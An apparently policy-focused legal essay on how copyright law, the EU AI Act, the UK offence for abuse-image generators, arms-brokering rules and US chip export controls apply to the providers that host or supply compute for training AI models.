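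In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI's models could reproduce much of the text in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights contained no readable text. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for analysis, didn't cover memorisation. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

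A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK, but still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. The law firm CMS reports that the court accepted that an AI model could in principle be an "article". But the court found that the weights didn't store Getty's photographs and so weren't an infringing copy.

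The evidence explains part of the difference. Stable Diffusion's weights take up a few gigabytes, and its developers trained it on some two billion images, which leaves roughly two bytes per image. A file of that size can't contain copies of all the training images, though it might contain a few that appeared many times. Popular lyrics appear on thousands of websites, and GEMA could get the models to repeat specific songs. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved infringement, which didn't depend on showing that the model stored photographs. The judge rejected that reading of the statute.

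The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which also loses some detail but is still a copy. It found that Suno infringed copyright by training the model, by offering it to the public and through its output. The court also applied American fair use law to the training in the United States. Training in a foreign data centre may therefore protect the developer less in Munich than it did in London.

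The MP3 comparison is persuasive for works that people can extract from a model, but it doesn't show that the model contains every work in its training data. A notice about a particular song should therefore be stronger if the sender includes the prompt and the resulting text, though a host still might not be able to reproduce the result without running the model.

The English position may change. In a second ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new, important and open to reasonable disagreement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal was about to reach the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects a Getty win to affect downloadable weights but presumably not a model that people in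 the UK use through a foreign server. If Getty wins, a convincing complaint could be enough to give a host with weights on British machines reason to believe that it holds an infringing copy.

An adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns the model's responses, which are much easier to compare with the original article than its weights.

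### The same notice, sent to two companies

Suppose one of the people in the intimate images used during the short rental took the original photograph as a selfie, so she owns the copyright. Months after the training ended, she finds the fine-tuned model on a site that hosts weights. She sends the site a notice that identifies her photograph, gives the model's web address and her contact details, and includes the required statements about her rights and good faith.

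The host can find and remove the file within minutes. It doesn't have to decide whether the weights contain her photograph, because section 512 protects it from the customer's claims if it removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Her argument is also better than Getty's, since a model fine-tuned on a few pictures is more likely to memorise them than one trained on billions. The customer can demand the model back, but only by giving a name and address and accepting a US court's jurisdiction, which someone who makes such images is unlikely to do.

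In the EU she wouldn't need the copyright, because unlawfully shared private images are themselves illegal content. The host would still have to connect the model to that illegality. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice gives a host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice would probably meet that test if the model's download page displayed sample images of her, but probably not if the model were a file with a meaningless name and no description. Even if the host removed the model, she would have to send a new notice to every other site where it appears.

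If she sends the same notice to the cloud provider the customer used to train the model, the provider has nothing to remove. Other customers have since used the eight chips, the customer's disk is gone, and the notice gives the address of a file on somebody else's website. Under section 512, a notice also doesn't count as evidence of knowledge unless it identifies material the provider can locate.

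She might want the customer's name. Section 512 lets copyright owners get a subpoena from a court clerk without filing a lawsuit, but the request must include a valid takedown notice. In *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003), an appeals court refused to allow such subpoenas against a company that had only carried the data, because it had no stored material to take down. The same objection seems to apply to the cloud provider used for training. She could still sue the unknown customer and ask the judge for a subpoena, which is slower and more expensive, or go to the police. None of this works unless the provider kept its records and had the customer's real name.

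The result would be different if the customer had left a copy of the weights on a rented disk. The cloud provider would then also be a host, and could delete the file, or block access to the whole disk if it was encrypted. It could also close the account. The notice would be effective because the provider stored the weights, and the fact that they were also trained there would add very little.

A host can have much more control over a model than a supplier of compute, as a 2022 dispute shows. Stability AI, which had donated compute for training Stable Diffusion, asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to take down version 1.5 after another company, Runway, published it there. Runway replied that it had developed the model with researchers in Munich, and thanked Stability for the compute. Stability withdrew the request.

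### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act assigns its main duties for general-purpose models to the model's "provider", which doesn't mean the same as "compute provider". An organisation is the provider if it develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A cloud company that only rents out chips does neither, so it isn't the provider, however much computing power it supplies.

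The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this definition to more complicated projects. A company that commissions a model from another company and releases it is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

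A public supercomputing centre could therefore become the provider if it coordinated a project and released the resulting model in the EU, and supplying the machines wouldn't exempt it. In Switzerland, the national supercomputing centre supplied the machines for the language model Apertus and is also a partner in the project, along with two universities. The donor in the research grant would become the provider only if it did much more than approve a proposal, for example by commissioning the model and releasing it under its own name.

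A company that modifies an existing model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines' rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23. Reaching it would take eight chips more than three years and cost about $460,000, on the same assumptions as before. The short rental uses 10^21 FLOP, so its customer wouldn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The test therefore doesn't cover a modification that uses little computation but makes a model much more harmful.

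*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes combining a compute threshold with a test of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. It would also treat anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act as a new manufacturer under EU product liability law. The combined test seems better than compute alone, since a model's new purpose can matter more than the amount of compute used to fine-tune it. But it still assigns responsibility to the party that modifies the model, so a cloud provider would be affected only if it modified the model itself, for example by heavily fine-tuning a developer's model and selling the result under its own brand.

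Compute suppliers may still have to cooperate with developers. The documentation that the AI Act requires for many general-purpose models includes the computation and energy used in training, and a developer may need its compute supplier's records to calculate these. For high-risk AI systems, suppliers of certain tools and services must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. None of this makes the supplier responsible for the model, and the AI Act leaves the hosting protection in the Digital Services Act unchanged.

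### The UK offence for image generators

The UK has made one type of AI model illegal. The government introduced the offence in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and it is now in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an AI image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offence in a new Act may take effect later than the Act itself, and it can't apply to conduct before that date.

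This avoids the argument about whether weights contain copies of illegal pictures, because prosecutors only have to prove what somebody made or adapted the model for. A general image generator that people sometimes misuse shouldn't qualify, but a fine-tune made to produce illegal images of children should. The law would apply to the short rental only if the customer had adapted the model to make such images.

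Internet services have exemptions for transmitting, caching and hosting, much like those in EU law. A host that doesn't know it is storing such a generator doesn't commit the offence, provided it removes the file promptly after finding out. The exemptions don't obviously cover running a training job. This shouldn't matter for most compute providers, because the customer, not the provider, adapts the model, and the hosting exemption should cover the files on the provider's disks.

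A provider that knew about the plan would be in a different position, because the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. Someone at a cloud company who read the customer's plan in a support ticket and then extended the rental could be committing this offence. In *Cox*, by comparison, knowing what the customer would do wasn't enough for contributory copyright liability. It makes sense to hold a supplier to a stricter standard when the tool has no lawful purpose and the harm is this serious.

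The government also announced in November 2025 that it would let authorised organisations test whether models can produce such material. Without an exemption, a safety tester might commit an offence just by trying to create an illegal image. A cloud provider that hosts these tests would presumably want to see the tester's authorisation, which is much easier to check than the contents of an encrypted training run.

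### What is a US safe harbour worth after *Cox*?

Cox won without a safe harbour. An earlier court decision had found that the company couldn't use section 512 because it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* notes that Cox had terminated only 32 repeat infringers. After *Cox*, a provider that rents out general-purpose chips and doesn't encourage infringement isn't contributorily liable, so it doesn't need section 512 to protect it from that liability. If a publisher complains about a customer's dataset, the provider therefore has much less reason to interrupt a $140 million training run.

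Section 512 is not obsolete, though, because it can still protect a provider from a claim that it directly infringed copyright by storing or distributing a user's files. This protection is more valuable to a site that offers weights for download than to a training cloud, particularly if US courts agree with the Munich court that a model can contain copies. A safe harbour may also let a provider end a lawsuit before it has to defend its intentions to a jury.

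The safe harbour offers less help against vicarious liability, because a provider that controls the infringement and profits directly from it also loses the safe harbour. The two tests for control differ slightly. Under section 512, courts have generally required more than the power to remove files or close accounts, so a cloud provider could keep the safe harbour even if a court found it had enough control for vicarious liability. The investor in the dedicated cluster could rely less on this difference if it had negotiated a say in the training.

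Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) quotes lawyers who say that *Cox* didn't immunise platforms that ignore piracy, and predicts that copyright owners will turn to Congress. The Congressional Research Service raises the option of making some of the safe harbour's conditions mandatory. Congress would have to rewrite those conditions for compute, since a duty to remove files does little about a model that has already left the provider's servers. Some proposals would instead offer protection to providers that check their customers, but this is only an incentive if the provider would otherwise face liability.

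The safe harbour matters more to providers in Europe, where *Cox* doesn't apply. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's top court held that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows about a specific illegal upload and doesn't act promptly. A German host of model weights would therefore risk liability if it ignored a well-documented notice about memorised lyrics. The cloud provider whose hardware was used to train the model would face little risk from the same notice, unless it still had a copy of the weights.

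## Could compute be governed like arms brokering?

Courts and safe harbours mostly deal with a supplier after something has gone wrong. Arms-brokering law instead requires people to get permission before they arrange a weapons deal, even if they never own or touch the weapons.

States regulate arms brokers because ordinary export licences only cover weapons leaving their own territory. A businessman in London can find a seller of missiles in Ukraine, agree the price and hire the aircraft to take them to South Sudan, all without exporting anything from the UK. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2003/468/CFSP* (2003) sets out brokering rules meant to prevent people from getting around arms embargoes in this way.

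A compute provider's position is partly similar to an arms broker's. It makes a model possible without owning it, and the customer, the chips and the model's users can be in three different countries.

### How US law treats brokers

Congress extended the Arms Export Control Act to brokers in 1996. The US Code defines brokering broadly, to include financing, transport, freight forwarding and the "taking of any other action that facilitates" the manufacture, export or import of military goods or services. The detailed rules are in Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, *Registration and Licensing of Brokers*.

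Part 129 covers Americans and American companies anywhere in the world, foreigners in the United States, and foreign companies abroad that Americans own or control. They become brokers if they act on someone else's behalf to facilitate even one deal, for example by negotiating it or finding a buyer.

A broker has to register with the State Department every year. The fee has been $3,000 since January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Import Export Registration Fees to See Significant Increase*. Registration doesn't authorise any particular deal. The broker needs prior approval to deal in certain American-made military goods, including firearms, tanks and missiles. Deals in foreign-made military goods also need prior approval, though many deals among close allies are exempt. The application has to name everyone who may take part and describe the goods, their quantity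 and value, the end user and the intended use. An approval can last up to four years.

Brokers must also report their deals each year, including who took part and who was paid. The department's policy is to refuse approval for deals involving embargoed countries, and anyone who knows or has reason to know of such a deal must report it immediately. A wilful violation of the Act can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The department can also impose civil penalties without proving that the violation was wilful.

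The exclusions matter most for compute. Part 129 doesn't cover legal advice, work that one affiliated company does for another, or administrative services such as providing office space and equipment. It also exempts firms whose only business is finance, insurance, transport, customs brokering or freight forwarding. A bank that gives an arms dealer an ordinary letter of credit doesn't have to register, but it loses the exemption if its employees help arrange the deal or it holds title to the weapons. Even exempt firms must obey the embargo rules.

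This exemption was a compromise. According to the US Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), two commenters asked the department to reconsider treating finance, insurance and transport as brokering. The department kept these activities in the definition but exempted firms that do nothing else.

### The UK, the EU and the Arms Trade Treaty

The UK sets stricter controls on more dangerous goods. The government's guidance, *Export controls*, describes three categories. Category A includes cluster munitions and torture equipment, and the UK bans trade in them. Category B includes small arms, missiles, tanks and combat aircraft, and category C covers the rest of the military list and some riot-control substances. Anyone dealing in category B or C goods needs a licence if they know or have reason to believe that their actions may move the goods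 from one foreign country to another.

The controls on categories A and B apply to British people and companies wherever they are, while those on category C apply only to activities in the UK. A firm that only provides finance or insurance needs no licence for category B or C goods, but the guidance gives no similar exemption for transport. The controls cover missiles but not military software or technology, so they wouldn't apply to someone who brokered a missile's targeting model, unless separate sanctions applied.

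The EU's Common Position defines brokers more narrowly, as people who negotiate or arrange arms transfers between countries outside the EU, or who trade arms they own between such countries. Brokers should get a licence for each transaction, and member states should keep records of licence holders for at least ten years. States may choose whether to register brokers, and the EU encourages them to consider controlling brokering by their resident nationals abroad. Six years after the EU adopted these rules, the paper *The Common Position on the control of arms brokering* argued that the EU should make registration compulsory, along with controls on brokering abroad and on related services.

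Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, is more general still. The treaty doesn't define brokering, but each party must regulate it within its jurisdiction. Measures can include requiring brokers to register or obtain written authorisation.

| Rule | Finance and insurance | Transport | Activities of own nationals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 129 | Exempt if the firm does nothing else | Exempt if the firm does nothing else | Covered |
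| UK, category A | Banned | Banned | Covered |
| UK, category B | Exempt if that is the only involvement | Needs a licence | Covered |
| UK, category C | Exempt if that is the only involvement | Needs a licence | Not covered |
| EU Common Position | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left to member states |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 10 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left to the parties |

Lawmakers have had trouble deciding how to treat companies that help with a deal without arranging it. The US and UK both exempt most ordinary finance, but they treat freight differently. Compute for training seems closer to freight than to finance, because the provider supplies a physical service that the customer can't do without. Unlike a compute provider, though, a freight company handles the finished weapon.

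### Who gets caught?

In June 2026 a London jury convicted David Greenhalgh, a British businessman, and his Greek partner Christos Farmakis of brokering arms without licences between 2009 and 2016. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of illegal international arms trafficking in landmark UK prosecution* (2026), they tried to supply helicopters, fighter jets, missile systems and tens of thousands of rifles to countries under UK embargoes, including Libya and Sudan.

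The offence was being "knowingly concerned in acts calculated to promote" the unlicensed supply of arms. The men's emails were strong evidence that they acted knowingly. They discussed forging end-user certificates, the documents that state who will receive the weapons, and Farmakis wrote that any activity without one was illegal. Neither had ever applied for a licence. Greenhalgh had routed deals through his foreign companies, but UK controls still applied to him as a British national, as HMRC's *Arms dealer guilty of illegal weapons deals* explains.

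A judge sentenced both men to 16 years in prison, Farmakis in his absence. Only one charge involved weapons that reached a buyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *British arms broker sentenced to 16 years over banned weapons deals*. The authorities found the scheme because Farmakis used his work email account, which forwarded a message to his boss.

The US Department of Justice's *Bosnian National Sentenced for Violating International Sanctions Against North Korea* (2026) describes another sale that never happened. Sasa Micev, a Bosnian arms dealer, worked with a partner in New Mexico to buy anti-aircraft missiles from North Korea. They travelled to Turkey in 2020 to complete the deal, but it collapsed in a dispute over the price. Micev knew the deal was illegal, and received five years in prison. He pleaded guilty under sanctions law, not Part 129, which may not have covered him as a foreigner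 working abroad.

It is hard to tell how many brokers avoid detection. In 2013 the US Department of State estimated that about 1,300 registered brokers, all foreign, would no longer need to register under its narrower definition. It expected 760 annual reports and 150 requests for approval. By April 2026 its estimates had risen to 1,142 reports (*60-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection*, US Department of State, 2026) and 170 requests (a second notice with the same title). These figures don't cover brokers who never register. Greenhalgh and Farmakis operated for seven years, and a government can't rely on accidental emails to catch brokers.

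### Could Part 129 already cover a cloud provider?

Arms brokering rules might apply to a compute provider in rare cases. Suppose a foreign arms manufacturer rents chips from an American cloud provider to train software that guides its missiles. The software could count as a military item, and training it looks like manufacture. The provider couldn't use the exemption for banks and carriers, because renting out chips isn't on the list of exempt businesses. Its better argument would be that a company selling its own service isn't acting on behalf of another. The argument that it only provides office equipment is weak, because the customer uses the equipment to make the product. The State Department gives official rulings on whether an activity is brokering, so a provider with such a customer would be wise to ask for one.

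Part 129 doesn't apply to most models because they aren't military items. If goods are covered by the Commerce Department's separate export rules, as many AI chips are, Part 129 also excludes helping to make them in the United States or export them. A government that wanted to license compute like arms brokering would need a new law.

### The case for copying it

A licence requirement is attractive mainly because the authorities don't have to wait for harm. Micev went to prison although no missile changed hands. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the victims' family had to connect the technology companies' services to a particular attack, and failed. A provider that supplied a large training run without a required licence would have broken the law whatever the model later did. Its own billing records would show how many chips it supplied.

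Brokering law also applies whether or not the broker owns the arms. A similar law for compute would impose duties on resellers and donors of research credits because they arranged the supply, even if they owned no chips.

A licensing office could also spot a training run that a developer had split among three cloud providers. If all three had to report the customer and the planned use, the office could add up the orders. This would work only if the customer used the same name with each provider or the providers had checked who was behind the orders.

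It would also help that such rules can apply across borders. An American cloud company could not avoid them by serving a customer through an Irish subsidiary with a data centre in Malaysia, just as Greenhalgh could not avoid UK law by using his companies abroad. But a law modelled on Part 129 would not cover a foreign cloud without American owners. This gap matters much more for the short rental than for the dedicated cluster, because small customers can easily switch to such a cloud. The problem is smaller for arms embargoes because the United Nations can make them binding on every member state, but there is no comparable agreement about which models nobody should help to train.

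### What goes on the list?

An arms broker nearly always has to know which weapon the buyer wants, and the licensing office can look it up on a list. But when a developer starts training a model from scratch, the weights are random numbers, so the compute provider has nothing to test yet.

A government could list training runs by size instead, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's models in 2026. The government could also require a licence when the customer's purpose is dangerous, as the UK already does for some exports. Under *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008), as it stood in 2019, anyone with grounds to suspect that unlisted civilian technology might be for weapons of mass destruction had to make reasonable enquiries and be satisfied that it wasn't before sending it out of the customs territory.

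That approach could work for compute if a customer said it wanted to design nerve agents, or if its proposal gave the provider reason to suspect this. It wouldn't work for a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at chemistry, because nobody would have had a suspicious purpose. It also wouldn't work for the short rental, where the customer's purpose is harmful from the start but the provider has no reason to suspect it.

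The government could instead require a licence to release the model once it is finished and can be tested. But this licence would apply to developers, since a provider that only supplied the training compute would have finished its work by then.

### Who is the end user?

A broker's application also has to name the end user. For compute, that would most obviously be the customer, and a licensing office could reasonably ask whether a particular company should get 30,000 chips. Identifying who will use the resulting model is much harder, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

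In the research grant, the donor could enter only "the public" as the end user. The licensing office could approve or refuse publication, but it couldn't approve only the well-meaning users. Refusing whenever someone might misuse a model would stop a great deal of useful research, and approving would do nothing about the misuse.

Naming a recipient doesn't solve the problem even for weapons. The State Department checks whether some buyers of American military goods are genuine and whether the goods went where they should. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that less than a third of the checks closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. The department chooses cases that look risky, so the rate for all exports is probably lower. An inspector can visit a named buyer and count the rifles, but there is no equivalent way to find out who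 has copied a model.

### How many licences?

The State Department expects about 170 requests for brokering approval a year, and an office that handles that many might also be able to review the largest training runs. A dedicated cluster takes long enough to set up that a review of several weeks need not delay it much. One approval could cover several models if it lasted up to four years, as approvals under Part 129 can.

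The short rental lasts less than four days and brings in about $1,500, half the fee for registering as an arms broker. The provider would pay such a fee only once a year, but getting each rental approved would probably take longer than the rental itself. Most similar customers are harmless, whereas the goods in an arms deal are nearly always weapons.

The UK's open general licences allow specified trades without a separate application for each one. A compute regulator could issue a similar licence for small rentals, on condition that providers kept records and checked customers' identities. This would be a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but the scheme would then have little in common with arms brokering, because for small customers it would amount to a know-your-customer rule.

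### Treating providers like banks

The way American rules treat banks may be a better model for most compute providers than the way they treat brokers. A provider that rented out chips on standard terms wouldn't need a licence for each customer, but it couldn't legally serve customers under an embargo and would have to report attempts to evade one. It would lose its exemption from licensing if it became directly involved in developing or distributing a model.

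The donor in the research grant is hard to classify. It chooses which projects to support, as a broker might, but earns nothing from them. The UK exempts some unpaid promotion of arms contracts but not free transport of the weapons, which seems closer to what the donor does. Still, approving a proposal isn't the same as arranging for strangers to misuse the result, so it would be reasonable to exempt the donor unless the proposal gave it reason for suspicion.

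For the dedicated cluster, the result would depend on what the provider did beyond building and running the machines. Its stake in the developer alone wouldn't end the exemption, because owning shares in the developer doesn't give it title to the model. If the provider's engineers helped design the training run, or if the provider sold the model through its own catalogue, it would struggle to claim it was only a supplier.

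Part 129's exclusion for work that one affiliate does for another would work badly for compute. Part 129 presumes that a company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the other's voting shares, unless someone else holds an equal or larger share. The exclusion may do little harm in the arms trade, where manufacturers and exporters must also register. But in a compute law that put no duties on developers, it would exempt the providers with the closest ties to their customers.

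Even the embargo rule requires a provider to know who its customers are. A bank usually has to verify a customer's identity before it opens an account. A cloud provider that skips this check can't tell whether a customer is under an embargo, and an embargoed customer has a strong reason to give a false name.

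## What do export controls already demand of data centres?

US export controls already require some data centres, including some abroad with no American owners, to find out who their customers are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian goods that also have military uses. They can apply to a chip long after it leaves the United States, because they also cover re-exports (sending it from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of user or use within a foreign country). Renting out a chip's computing power doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, and for years BIS held that it fell into none of them.

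### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the regulations applied to cloud computing, explaining that the provider could not see the applications its customers ran. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. It also wasn't the exporter of whatever a foreign customer produced on its machines and downloaded. By that reasoning, a cloud company whose foreign customer trained a model and downloaded the weights abroad would not have exported the model.

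BIS was also lenient when a rule was hard to follow because cloud providers pool their machines. One rule barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using certain exported computers, even remotely. BIS decided that this ban didn't apply to a cloud provider that couldn't tell which machine a user had reached.

Under the opinion, giving a customer software or technical help that isn't publicly available could still be an export. This matters for a provider like the one in the dedicated cluster case, whose engineers might advise a foreign developer on how to use the machines. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) kept the earlier opinion's main point and extended it to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading.

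The opinion became much more important in 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could generally still use the same chips remotely if the chips were in the United States or in a country that could receive them without a licence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

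### Weapons and military intelligence

Even in 2009, BIS warned that a separate restriction applied to cloud services. Under section 744.6 of the regulations, a "US person" needs a licence to provide any service they know will directly assist certain weapons programmes, even if nothing leaves the country. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. At the time, the restriction covered missile programmes in some countries and chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world.

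BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended export controls to cover support for some foreign military-intelligence work. The countries concerned include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

Under these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a provider can't avoid the restriction by saying that nobody told it for certain. The restriction also applies to rentals of any size. If a customer renting eight chips wrote in a support ticket that he was designing a nerve agent, an American provider would need a licence to keep serving him. The restriction doesn't cover the intimate images in the short rental, however clearly the customer describes them.

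In May 2025 BIS explained how it might apply these controls to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is about training models for companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China and Russia. It describes three activities that may need a licence:

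- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training
- letting such a company use chips that a cloud provider already has
- supporting the training in any way as a US person

In each case, the licence requirement applies only if the supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that helps a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant shouldn't need a licence on this basis.

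But BIS also says in the statement that access to chips for training has the "potential" to enable such uses in these countries. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) warns that the guidance, though not a regulation, gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements. BIS told companies not to "self-blind", and said it could add even foreign companies that had broken no rule to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. A careful foreign provider might therefore turn away Chinese AI developers even without evidence that they work for the military.

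BIS published separate advice on how to investigate buyers, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance recommends extra review of any data centre that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 chips.

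### The rule that never took effect

BIS issued this guidance while it was abandoning a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published that rule in January 2025, and it would have sorted countries into three tiers and controlled exports of advanced chips by tier. It was partly meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). JD Supra describes an exemption in the rule that required some buyers in allied countries to promise not to pass chips on elsewhere, including by renting out access to them.

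The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It continued to impose similar duties through individual licences, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes. In January 2026, for example, BIS (2026) said it would consider applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Among other conditions, the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A data centre may therefore have to check its customers as a legal condition of getting its chips.

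### Section 744.24

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights, and created a control specifically for data centres with remote customers, section 744.24. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while the public still had 60 days to comment.

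A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives certain companies a significant amount of computing power. BIS will review applications case by case. The companies concerned are those with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen therefore counts, but the Shanghai office of a French company doesn't. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider did not need to ask where its customer came from.

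Access can be direct or indirect, so selling through a reseller doesn't avoid the requirement. If a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore and knows that the reseller's only customer is a developer in Beijing, the developer's access counts. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them.

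Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Pooling computers can bring providers above the threshold under section 744.24, whereas in 2009 it had helped them escape a restriction.

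The licence requirement also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Thai cloud company buys second-hand chips for its Japanese customers, and two years later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It needs a licence before it gives the developer access, even though it had no part in the original export. It also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. Section 744.24 applies to the company because of the technology in its chips, whereas the arms brokering rules in Part 129 would apply only if Americans owned or controlled it.

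Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts one type of use, commercial recommender systems, from needing a licence because it considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, for example.

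The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore open a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but would still need a licence under section 744.24 to serve a large Chinese customer there.

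### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

It can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same result. TPP therefore avoids one difficulty in estimating FLOP, where the provider has to know which number format the customer used. The threshold is

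12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% utilisation, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, 760 chips can do

760 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about six trillion tokens, assuming roughly six operations per weight per token. The table compares this rental with a much smaller and a much larger one over the same period.

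| H100 chips | TPP | FLOP in 100 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 126,000 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $38,000 |
| 760 | 12 million | 2.6 × 10^24 | $3.6 million |
| 30,000 | 474 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $144 million |

The threshold is low compared with the 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110, which 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform. It affects only customers from certain countries. A threshold this low would be a nuisance if it applied to every customer.

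TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, not how much computation the customer does in total. A customer could keep 750 chips for a year and do more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching the threshold. It could also rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers, staying below the threshold at each. Splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down, but the chips could still run separate experiments or generate training data for one another. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will also fall as chips improve, and doubling the TPP of each chip would halve it to 380.

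It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each covered customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers combined. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", which suggests that it applies to each customer. But Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies", and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to covered customers from the rest. If covered customers count together, 95 unrelated rentals of eight chips each would be enough to reach the threshold. A self-service cloud in Singapore could easily have that many Chinese customers on an ordinary day, and would have to keep a running total.

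### Does the rule cover data centres in the United States?

The licence requirement apparently doesn't cover data centres in the United States. It applies only to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and the regulations use the last term for transfers within a foreign country. Delivering chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and neither is giving a foreign customer an account there. BIS's summary of the new restrictions refers to "overseas data centers", although a later passage says "data centers, wherever located".

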